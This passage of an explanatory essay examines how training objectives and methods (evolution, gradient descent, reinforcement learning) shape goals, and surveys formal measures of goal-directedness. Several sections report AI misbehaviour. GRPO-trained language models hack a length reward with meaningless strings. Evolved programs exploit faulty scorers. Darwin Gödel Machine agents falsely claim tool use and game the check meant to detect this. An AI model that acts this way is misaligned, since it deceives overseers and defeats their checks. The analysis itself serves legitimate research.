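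The best reward function in the table therefore includes something that has no fitness value in itself but compensates for a limitation of the learner. A mouse that could take later rewards into account would learn to open the lid from the first reward function, and would also eat 50 pieces.

If the box were always empty, a mouse with the second reward function would keep opening it for the extra reward, although this contributed nothing to its fitness. Fitness explains how the mouse came to have that reward function, which explains why it keeps opening the empty box. Whoever runs the search still chooses F, so in an engineering project fitness and the reward function both derive from the designer's objective.

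### Objectives that agents choose

Ackley and Littman's creatures, like the mouse, have a standard that stays fixed for life. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) proposes that an agent could instead keep choosing new objectives for itself. He defines a subjective function as a higher-order objective that depends on the agent's own state, and his main example is expected prediction error.

In this example, the agent chooses a goal state g and receives a reward of 1 for reaching it. Let V(s) be the discounted reward that the agent can actually expect from state s, and V̂(s) its estimate of that value. At each step, the prediction error is

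δ = R + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s),

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the next state. The error is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted. If we add up the discounted errors over a whole run, every later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. What remains is

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s).

The agent chooses the goal with the highest U. Suppose a mouse knows how to reach a nearby corner, so V and V̂ are both 0.9 and U is 0. For a locked room, V and V̂ are both 0, so U is again 0. For a distant corner, V is 0.73 but V̂ is only 0.2, so U is 0.53 and the mouse goes there. As it learns the route, V̂ rises towards 0.73, U falls towards 0 and the mouse chooses another goal. Gershman argues that such an agent would keep choosing goals that are neither too easy nor too hard.

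It is unclear how the mouse could know U. If 0.2 is its best estimate of the distant corner's value, it has no better estimate to compare that with. Gershman assumes that V̂ changes slowly or not at all while the agent calculates its errors, so a more recent estimate might serve for comparison. But he says the framework is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and he leaves computational tests to future work.

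His evidence comes from psychology. In one experiment, researchers asked children to fetch a pencil, and most took one within easy reach. But when the researchers invited children to make a game of it, the children preferred pencils they had to jump for. This fits the idea that people choose goals they can learn from, though the children may simply have enjoyed jumping.

Gershman doubts that a single ultimate objective, such as reproductive fitness, can cover all intelligence, and he thinks that attributing intelligence to natural selection does little in practice to show how it works. But part of his own account relies on selection. An agent that can choose its rewards might decide to find everything rewarding, and he answers that animals which enjoy falling off cliffs don't live long. An artificial agent may face no such danger, so its designer has to choose a subjective function that is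 hard to cheat. He argues that expected prediction error is hard to cheat because an agent that made every state rewarding would soon come to expect the reward, and U would fall to 0.

Whether these agents define their own objectives depends on which objective we mean. The mouse selects the distant corner without anyone else having to think of it first. But the designer wrote the rule that made the corner attractive, and the mouse cannot change that rule. Gershman acknowledges that one could rewrite the arrangement as an ordinary reinforcement learning task by including the agent's internal state in the description of its environment. The reward function would then be fixed again, though the places the mouse seeks would keep changing.

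## Experiments that keep the objective and change the method

The CoinRun agent and the programs in Tierra differ in so many ways that comparing them reveals little about gradient descent or breeding themselves. It is fairer to compare two methods with the same objective. If the objective alone determined the finished system's goal, the choice of method could affect only how fast the system improves and how well it eventually performs.

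### Stacking blocks by breeding

In *Genetic Programming* (1992), John Koza bred programs to solve a larger version of the blocks problem. Nine blocks carry the letters of "universal". Some start in a single stack, in any order, and the rest start on the table. A program has to finish with the stack spelling the word, and its fitness is the number of starting positions, out of 166, from which it does so. A planner could use the same condition as its goal test.

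Koza's programs had three sensors. CS names the block on top of the stack. TB names the highest block that is in its right place, along with everything below it, and NN names the block that should go on top of TB. The programs could also move a block to the stack (MS) or to the table (MT), test whether two things are equal (EQ), negate (NOT), and repeat an action until a condition holds (DU). One early program was

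`(DU (MS NN) (NOT NN))`

which keeps adding the next needed block until no more are needed. It scored 10, because it works only if the blocks already in the stack are right. By the tenth generation, breeding had produced

`(EQ (DU (MT CS) (NOT CS)) (DU (MS NN) (NOT NN)))`

which scored 166. The first loop moves blocks to the table until the stack is empty, and the second builds the word. EQ compares the results of the two loops, which is pointless, but it has to run both of them first.

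A perfect score on 166 of the 986,410 possible starting positions does not prove that the program works from all of them, but anyone who reads the program can see that it does. It is inefficient, though. If eight of the nine blocks are already in place, it makes 17 moves, while a planner that looks for the shortest plan needs one. When Koza included efficiency in the fitness function, breeding produced a program that stops clearing the stack once the top block is right.

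A planner reads its goal from a line of text, but Koza's evolved program does not contain the word "universal". It relies on the sensor NN, and Koza wrote the order of the letters into that sensor's code. If somebody changes that order, the same evolved program will build the new word. The editing test therefore does find a goal, but in the sensor code, which did not evolve.

The program can also recover from some accidents that a robot following a finished list of moves could not. If a block falls back onto the table during the second loop, NN identifies that block and the program replaces it. But if somebody drops a wrong block onto the stack during that loop, the program puts the next letter on top of it, because it never goes back to the first loop.

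Koza's program came from one successful run, which doesn't show how often breeding succeeds. *Block stacking*, a web page about a later method called gene expression programming, reports that 70 per cent of 100 runs succeeded for the same word. Each run used 30 programs, 100 generations and only ten starting positions. The failed runs had the same objective and method as the successful ones, and differed only in their random numbers. Someone comparing two methods with one run each could easily mistake this kind of luck for an effect of the method.

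### Learners that change their own data

A system that predicts which articles people will click on can become more accurate by getting better at prediction or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied which learning methods do the latter when the performance measure stays the same.

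In their simplest test, a learner adjusts two numbers, a and b, to predict two random targets, and the loss is the squared error. Both targets average zero, so 0 and 0 would be the best predictions if the predictions didn't affect the targets. But whenever b is above 0.5, the first target is exactly 0 at the next step. If both targets otherwise have a variance of 1, predicting 0 and 0 gives an average total error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step, while keeping a at 0 and b just above 0.5 gives about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25.

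Gradient descent does not find this lower-loss solution. The slope of the current loss with respect to b is 2b on average, which always pulls b towards 0. The calculation leaves out the benefit, which arrives one step later.

The researchers then added population-based training, which tunes settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel by gradient descent and selects among them at regular intervals. The worst 20 per cent receive copies of the weights and settings of the best 20 per cent, and every learner's settings then change slightly at random. Selection compares losses at the end of an interval, by which time a high b has already made the first target predictable. With large populations, learners often ended up with b above 0.5, although the loss function had not changed.

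The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 and lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so that only the immediate reward counted and the agents should have learned to defect. Ordinary training produced defectors, but under population-based training with large populations and short intervals, the agents often cooperated.

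Two control experiments suggest that something other than evolution caused the cooperation. In one, the researchers replaced selection with a reinforcement learning rule that raised the total reward over an interval. Cooperation appeared again, but only when the interval was longer than one step.

The other control had no second level of training. It used Q-learning, in which the agent keeps an average of the rewards that each action has earned and usually takes the action with the higher average. If each action followed defection and cooperation equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually defects after defecting and cooperates after cooperating, which pulls the average for defecting towards −0.5 and the average for cooperating towards 0. In 10 of 30 runs that started with an invented memory of a bad experience of defecting,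 the agent went on cooperating most of the time. Without that memory, the agents always defected.

In both the first control and population-based training, some part of the process compares results after a learner's actions have had their effects. In one sense, then, the objective did change. Gradient descent reduces the error of each prediction in the current situation, while selection reduces the error that results from a way of predicting, including through its effects on later situations. The formula for J is the same, but it scores a different x. A programmer who added selection only to tune the learning rate could easily overlook this change.

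The effect seems robust for the simple tests, since it follows from the arithmetic and appears with two different outer methods. It also nearly disappears when the researchers rotate the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that another learner gets the benefit of each investment. How often the effect occurs depends on population size and interval length.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. I would put less weight on this result because it held only if the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests. Below 60 per cent accuracy, population-based training changed the users less than ordinary training did. Rotating the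 learners did not help here.

Neither simple test requires the learner to have goals about the future. The learner in the first test consists of just two numbers. If the link between b and the first target were removed after training, the learner would keep predicting 0.5 for the second target without any benefit. The steering towards easy data happened in the training process and would resume only if training did.

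### Weights that survive disturbance

Evolution strategies maximize fitness averaged over nearby points, so they can favour a wide peak over a higher, narrower one. Lehman and colleagues illustrated this with the ring-shaped landscape and also tested whether it matters for a network of realistic size. They trained the same kind of network, with about 167,000 weights, in three ways to control a simulated humanoid robot whose fitness depends on walking fast without wasting energy. They used an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that copies and mutates the best 5 per cent of its population, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients and does not disturb the weights at random.

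The researchers chose networks that all scored about 6,000, so differences in skill would not affect the comparison. For each network, they made 1,000 copies with small random changes to the weights and tested each copy 100 times. The robustness score is the median result of the copies divided by the result of the original, so 0.5 means a typical altered copy scores half as much as the original.

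With ten networks per method, the evolution strategy's networks were significantly more robust than the others. TRPO, a gradient-based method, came second and the genetic algorithm came last, so the results do not separate evolution from gradient descent. The genetic algorithm's networks did worse than TRPO's even when the researchers altered the networks by only the small amount that the genetic algorithm had used in breeding.

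Ten networks per method is a small sample, but the main result is in the direction expected from theory, and the same effect appears in the simple landscapes. In one of them, fitness rises along a narrowing path. With a large σ (the size of the random changes), the evolution strategy stops partway because too many of its copies would fall off the path. With a small σ it goes further, much as gradient following does. The effect therefore depends on σ, which the programmer chooses. The comparison with the genetic algorithm is harder to interpret because its random changes were about nine times smaller than the evolution strategy's, as larger ones had stopped it from learning at all.

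A robust walker and a fragile one may still have the same goal, or neither may have a goal. Lehman and colleagues measured robustness to changes in the weights, and they leave open whether it brings robustness to changes in the surroundings. A more direct test would be to train one network on CoinRun with an evolution strategy and another with reinforcement learning, using the same levels and reward, and then move the coin. Both networks might learn to run to the right, since a rule that simple probably survives small changes to the weights.

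### One reward for a language model

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) come closer to that kind of test in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which adapts evolution strategies to language models with up to eight billion weights. Each step tests only 30 versions of the model, each with altered weights, on a set of questions. Each version always gives its most probable answer, so all the variation comes from the weights. Reinforcement learning instead keeps the weights fixed while the model answers and varies the choice of each token.

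The first task was Countdown, in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared their method with two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and two versions of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For reinforcement learning, it shows only the best of the three results for each model.

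| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| LLaMA 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

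The evolution strategy did best with all seven models. On average it added 36 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best reinforcement learning result. Every method evaluated the same number of training examples. The researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same evolution settings for all of them.

The direction of this result looks fairly reliable for Countdown, but the size of the lead, which ranges from 2 to 28 points, may not be. Qiu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made little progress unless two settings were just right, and they searched only a small grid of values, so a wider search might narrow the gap. The difference is in competence, and a change of method could produce that even if the objective did fix the goal.

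The second task is more relevant to goals. The researchers trained the Qwen model with seven billion weights to give short answers, using the reward

R = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|.

For "Name one primary color", the shortest recorded correct answer was "Red". Any three-character answer therefore earns the maximum reward of 0, whether it is "Red", "Sky" or "#%&". As with the cheese that was always in the corner, the reward does not distinguish what the designers wanted from anything else that scores as well.

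GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designer did not want. The evolution strategy reached similar rewards and showed no reward hacking.

Qiu and colleagues could stop GRPO from hacking by adding a penalty for drifting away from the original model's answers. But the evolution strategy had no such penalty, so the two methods then had different objectives. Their objectives were the same only when GRPO's penalty was set to zero, and in that case GRPO sometimes hacked.

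Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. They argue that a version of the model that hacks the reward usually has neighbours that score badly, so a method that raises the average score of a whole neighbourhood will tend to avoid it. Reinforcement learning also makes a random choice at every token, which gives it many chances to find a meaningless symbol that earns reward. This is plausible, but nothing in the reward implies that sensible short answers have better neighbours than nonsense of the same length. If a large region of weights produced short nonsense, averaging would not steer the model away from it. The evolved models also tended to drift less from the original than the GRPO models did, and staying close to a model that writes real words may be enough to explain why they kept doing so. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation still needs direct evidence.

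The samples are also small. The main comparison has four runs for each setting and two settings for the evolution strategy, which makes eight evolution runs. A method that hacked the reward in 30 per cent of runs would still have about a 6 per cent chance of not hacking it in any of eight runs. The researchers also kept only settings with a high average reward, and GRPO's averages exclude the runs that hacked the reward. The evidence that evolution gives more consistent rewards is somewhat better. The standard deviation between runs was 0.004 and 0.008 for the two evolution settings and between 0.038 and 0.062 for GRPO, a large gap even with four runs each.

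The claim that evolution is less prone to reward hacking is based on one model, one task and a few runs. The experiment's examples are enough to support the weaker claim that two methods can earn similar rewards through different behaviour.

### Mutations written by a language model

Other systems use evolution to choose among programs that a neural network writes. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites parts of some of the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as the fitness function. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with high scores go back into the database, and the system also maintains some variety, for example by keeping good programs of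 different lengths.

These experiments can combine all three families. A language model, which is a neural network, generates changes, selection determines which ones survive, and the result is ordinary code that a person can read. The model's training objective is unrelated to the user's problem. The user describes that problem twice, in English for the model and as a scoring function for selection, and the two descriptions may not match.

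When the scoring function differs from the intended goal, the scoring function determines which programs survive. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, lists "meaningless progress" among the difficulties. For instance, a program might return a value of an unexpected type and get a high score without solving anything. AlphaEvolve cannot modify its evaluator, a precaution similar to the one Lenat took with EURISKO. But protecting the scoring code does not help if the code mishandles a program's output.

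*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an attempt to evolve functions that rank singularities, which are points where a shape has a corner or crosses itself. Geometers smooth out a singularity by repeating an operation called a blow-up, and the rank was meant to improve as this process went on. In the first few runs, some functions exploited the number of "exceptional divisors" created so far, which the simulator had made available by mistake. That number grows as the process continues, so a rank based on it can keep improving even if the singularity does not. The paper concludes that the meaning of an evolved function depends on the test cases, the available information and the details of the scoring.

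The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further because the programs it evolves are coding agents that rewrite their own code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes how it keeps an archive of agents and grows a branching tree from them, so several lines of development can continue at once. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, has the same task but a different selection criterion. It guides the search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and its descendants, so an agent with a modest score can still be a good parent.

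*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes an experiment in which agents had to fix their habit of claiming to have used a software tool when they had not. The researchers inserted special markers whenever an agent really used a tool, then looked for the same markers in the agent's own text, where they would indicate an imitation. One agent improved its score somewhat by legitimate means. Another got a high score by satisfying the check for signs of false claims while still making the claims.

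The paper also reports that this happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions while they rewrote themselves. Random mutations could not have used this information, but a language model can read the checking code and write changes to suit it.

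## Formal measures and philosophical tests of having a goal

A coding agent that gets a high score by satisfying a faulty check may or may not be pursuing that score, depending on what it takes to have a goal. For Daniel Dennett, a system has a goal if the intentional stance is a good way to predict what it will do. An observer taking this stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and works out what such an agent would do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe this strategy and another that Dennett distinguishes, the physical stance. There the observer predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what the thing consists of.

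A stone does not qualify as having a goal, because physics explains why a thrown stone follows a parabola and saying that it wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Although AlphaGo's policy network can play well by only reacting to the board, without searching ahead, "it wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights.

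Dennett's test ignores how a system works inside, so it applies in the same way to a planner, a neural network and a genome.

### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a formula called maximum entropy goal-directedness. In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which, chosen at random, contains cheese. The mouse can tell which one and moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The candidate goal is a utility function that gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

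The first step is to work out how a mouse with this goal would behave. If we assumed that it never made mistakes, a single wrong turn would refute the hypothesis, so the measure allows for every level of competence. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, it takes the policy that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of this randomness.) That way, the model assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does. Here these policies all have the form

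P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)),

where β stands for competence. A mouse with a β of 0 tosses a coin, one with a large β almost always gets the cheese, and one with a negative β tends to avoid it.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts the real mouse. This is ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The third is to measure how good the prediction is, using the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves:

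0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Predicting the moves with a coin toss would give ln ½ = −0.69. The score is the improvement over the coin toss, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

These numbers measure evidence. Over ten moves, the first mouse's typical behaviour is about seven times as probable if it is pursuing the goal as if it is choosing by coin toss. For the perfect mouse, the ratio is 1,024.

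Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, because halving β cancels it out. The score is always 0 for outcomes the system cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the same utility function with a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they use the unsigned version for simplicity.

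They also tested the measure on a 4 × 10 grid. An agent has to get from one top corner to the other without stepping onto a cliff between them, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They calculated the best policy for a goal area of one to four squares and scored it in two ways.

| Squares in the goal area | Score for the reward used to find the policy | Score for the best-fitting utility function found |
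|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

With a larger goal area, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of a goal. The values in the last column stay high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour better. The measure can therefore give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one the designers specified, even when the policy is optimal for the specified goal.

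In another experiment on this grid, the researchers made a tenth of the agent's actions random, and the score for the specified reward was only 2.4. The score was probably low because the formula is based on the assumption that systems with goals make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while this agent was as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### The candidate goal and the unit

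We can use the same formula to compare different kinds of system in the two-square world. A planner whose goal test is "the mouse has the cheese" scores 0.69 for the goal of getting the cheese. A network that always turns right gets the cheese half the time, so no value of β predicts its moves better than a coin toss, and it scores 0 for that goal. It scores 0.69 for the goal of being on the right-hand square.

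If the cheese had always been on the right, the network would have scored 0.69 for both goals, because the score covers only the situations in which somebody observed the network.

Some systems take their goal from an instruction. Suppose a planner receives the word "left" or "right" at random and goes to that square. It scores 0 if the candidate goal is to reach one particular square, because it goes to each half the time, but 0.69 if the candidate goal is to reach whichever square the instruction names. A language model that follows its prompt would also appear to have no goal if the tester left the prompt out of the candidate goal.

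If a bred mouse always goes to the cheese, and eating it raises the chance of leaving offspring from 0.1 to 0.9, the mouse scores 0.69 for both cheese and offspring. MacDermott and colleagues prove more generally that if a system's choices affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, the system scores at least as high for the earlier outcome as for the later one. Finding out which of the two the mouse steers towards would require breaking the link between them, for example by sterilising the mouse. It would then score 0 for offspring, but still 0.69 for cheese if it kept eating it.

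The result also depends on what we count as the system. In a population where 80 per cent of mice always approach the cheese and 20 per cent always avoid it, every member scores 0.69. But if we draw a new mouse at random for each trial and score the series of choices as a whole, 80 per cent of the choices are towards the cheese and the score is 0.19, the same as for the single unreliable mouse. Giving the avoiders negative scores does not remove the difference, because the average member would then score 0.42.

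Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions, for the same reason that one can always find a reward function that a given policy maximises. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring policies on outcomes rather than actions. They note that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative.

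### Agents and devices

A coin toss is an easy rival to beat, since many systems without goals behave in a regular way. Orseau and colleagues compare each system with a mechanism instead. They describe it once as a device, which maps inputs directly to outputs, and once as an agent, which usually takes one of the best actions for some utility function and otherwise makes a mistake. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

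P(agent) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability that the agent descriptions, averaged together, give to the observed behaviour, and M_d is the same for the device descriptions.

In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid that contained four coloured balloons. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while a device could react only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it ran in circles or turned at each wall, it was almost certainly a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because a device would have had difficulty getting there at all. A random path came out as a device with a probability of 0.92, although neither description predicted it well, because the method can only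 choose between the two.

In one case, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Modelling it as an agent that can change goals explained this path far better than modelling it as a device, but modelling it as an agent with a fixed goal explained the path far worse. Whether the triangle is judged to have a goal therefore depends on which goals the observer thought to include.

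Surprisingly, the same approach favors calling the mouse's genome of eight moves an agent if the genome follows a shortest path to the top right corner from every square. Suppose we see each move once. A device with a separate response for each square would produce this list with probability (1/4)⁸, or 1 in 65,536. An agent could be aiming for any of nine squares, which contributes a factor of 1/9. In four squares, two moves are equally good, which contributes a factor of 1/16. The unknown rate of mistakes contributes another factor of 1/9. Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,296, so the odds are about 51 to 1 that the list is an agent.

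### Adapting to changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. Orseau and colleagues' method might classify a rock as an agent because it happens to fit a pipe and block the water perfectly. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

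Their example is another mouse between two squares, this time on ice. The mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If the ice gets so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three quarters of the time, the two probabilities swap. A mouse that learns about the change and switches to going left passes the test.

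A thermostat alone fails the test, because if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. The thermostat and its design process pass together, because the designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most networks trained by reinforcement learning. The finished network usually fails because its weights no longer change, but the network and its training process pass together.

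Their reasoning also applies to breeding. If a programmer swaps the left and right controls, the list of eight moves will send the mouse into walls, even though the list counted as an agent at odds of 51 to 1. Further breeding would produce a new list. A planner passes without redesign if someone correctly describes to it what each move now does. A language model might also pass, despite its fixed weights, if the prompt mentions the swap and the model takes it into account.

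The result again depends on how the program is described. Many reinforcement learning programs contain an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic like the one in the CoinRun network. Kenton and colleagues' method identifies these as two agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate, and the critic's utility is the accuracy of that estimate. When the same program is modelled in less detail, the method identifies a single agent that tries to influence the reward.

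MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the method requires somebody to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as mechanisms, and that it can give different answers for the same causal structure depending on these labels. They prefer a graded score to a yes or no. But they acknowledge that their score covers only the original conditions, and suggest that testing under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from spurious ones. For example, if the cheese has always been on the right, moving it around lowers the right-turning network's score for cheese from 0.69 to 0.

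### Probes of network internals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, look for policies that suit many different reward functions. Their score compares two ways of picking a policy π at random:

G(π) = P(π, if we pick a reward function and take its best policy) / P(π, if we pick any policy).

For example, suppose a mouse can turn left into a closed room or right into a hall that leads to three other rooms, and each room has a random reward. A policy consists of a first turn and a choice of room in the hall, so there are six policies. Each policy that turns right is best if its room has the highest reward, which has a probability of 1/4, so its G is (1/4)/(1/6) = 1.5. Turning left is also best with a probability of 1/4, but three policies turn left, differing only in what the mouse would do in the hall. They split that probability equally, so each has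 a probability of 1/12 and a G of 0.5.

A mouse that wants the left-hand room and always goes there therefore scores a third as much as one that goes to a room off the hall. The measure gives higher scores to policies that keep options open. Consistent with this, high-scoring policies in Xu and Rivera's experiments with random ten-state environments tended to reach more states and to have fewer actions that left the state unchanged.

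Nobody can list the policies of a language model, so the researchers used activations for Llama-2-7B. They trained copies of the model on mathematics problems, computing the loss on every token for some copies and on only one or ten tokens per sequence for others. The sparser losses stood in for a goal that rewards a system rarely. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the copies by their activations. It ranked models trained on a different set of problems in the expected order, with the one-token models first and the every-token models last.

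This shows that the type of training leaves a detectable trace, but the trace need not be a goal. If the token is chosen at random, as the paper's main text describes, the loss on one token has the same average as the loss on all of them. In that case, the copies had essentially the same objective with different amounts of noise, and the classifier may have detected the difference in noise.

### Whether the scores are objective

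In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that none of these methods measures an objective property. A score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and people choose the model.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's cases against MacDermott and colleagues' measure are less damaging than they look. If a mouse lives in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to get cheese as any other, so the measure gives every such mouse a 0. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is then also the highest possible score, which makes all the mice equally goal-directed towards cheese. But a 0 here means that the observations contain no evidence for the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence does not imply a lack of goal-directedness. Putting cheese in the grid would show whether a mouse pursues it. A stone that cannot move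 also scores 0 because observing it provides no evidence for a goal.

If a second mouse competes for the cheese, the best move for each mouse depends on what the other will do, and the calculations quickly become impractical. This limits the measure to simple settings, a serious restriction for anyone who wants to use it on AI systems that deal with people and each other. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

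Their most persuasive objection is that behavioural tests can't identify exactly which goal an agent has. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tester can offer it other foods, much as Koch and colleagues made an agent choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Each test rules out some possible goals but always leaves others.

One can reply that the measure makes these choices explicit. Everyone who does the calculation with the same candidate goal, possible outcomes and setting will get the same number. For example, the network that always turns right scores 0 for randomly placed cheese, whatever the observer's opinion. This reply doesn't show that a system has one true goal, but Dennett's view doesn't require that either. Rajcic and Søgaard do not reject the scores as practical tools, provided people state the assumptions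 and use the scores in suitable settings.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is good evidence that reading raw weights is a poor way to find goals, but weaker evidence about activations, which researchers have used to find and alter plans in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

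### Goals that a system represents

Philosophers who treat beliefs and desires as causes of action require more than accurate predictions of a system's behavior to say it has a goal. On their view, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and this representation controls what the system does. A planner easily meets this condition, because changing the goal it is given changes the outcome its plans are meant to reach.

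*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives a practical reason for examining an agent's internals. Behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only if the agent maximises its utility perfectly, generalises perfectly to new environments, and acts in environments that the experimenter can fully observe and redesign. Language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

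Goal representation can also come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari, who based their definition of intentionality on American case law and philosophical texts. At level 0, a system has no goal representation and only reacts. At level 1, it can restate a goal but is unstable or easy to redirect, and at level 2 it maintains the goal within a single context. A planner is hard to place on this scale because its goal is stable if nobody edits the file, but anyone who can edit the file can easily redirect it, which is how we know that the goal controls the plan.

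Requiring a goal to be explicitly represented may be too strict for animals. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of mice in which brain cells tracked how far the animal had progressed through a task, and they take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. Researchers likewise found plans in the Sokoban network but no separate description of success. An animal's goal may also depend partly on its surroundings, for example if a mouse learns to look for something yellow and the only yellow thing around is cheese.

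### Goals that come from history

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked how an internal state came to control behaviour. Suppose a state in an animal's brain indicates that food is near, and the animal learns to approach when in this state because approaching has led to food. In Dretske's view, the state has acquired the function of indicating food, and what it indicates helps to explain why the animal moves. If an engineer connects a sensor to a motor, the explanation of the motor's movement depends on the engineer's purposes instead.

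Patrick Butlin applied this idea to machine learning in 2022. Supervised learning, in which a network learns from correct answers, and reinforcement learning both train a system to respond selectively to its inputs, so both seem to meet Dretske's criteria. Butlin argued that only the reinforcement learner is an agent. Its training takes account of how each output affects later inputs and rewards, whereas supervised learning improves each output separately.

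The distinction can separate two networks that behave identically. Suppose one network learns to control a mouse from rewards, and another learns from recordings of a skilled mouse. If both always go to the cheese, MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives them the same score, but only the first is an agent according to Butlin. Likewise, if a planner's stored moves match those in an evolved genome, only the genome has those moves because they succeeded in the past.

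It may seem odd that a past difference should matter if it doesn't affect what the system does now. A defender can reply that it matters once training resumes. If the controls are swapped, the first network will learn new moves from the rewards, while the second will go on copying the old recordings. This reply has little force if nobody ever trains the networks again.

The names of training methods can also be misleading. Krueger and colleagues' predictors came to influence their own future data under population-based training. By Butlin's reasoning, this process should probably be grouped with reinforcement learning, because it is sensitive to the effects of outputs. Large language models usually go through both training that is sensitive to these effects and training that is not.

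Dretske thought selection over generations differed from learning, since it explains why animals with a certain reflex exist but not why a particular animal's brain came to be wired that way. Other philosophers derive functions from selection. They disagree about whether a bred controller that never learns has an acquired function of its own.

### Purpose in evolution

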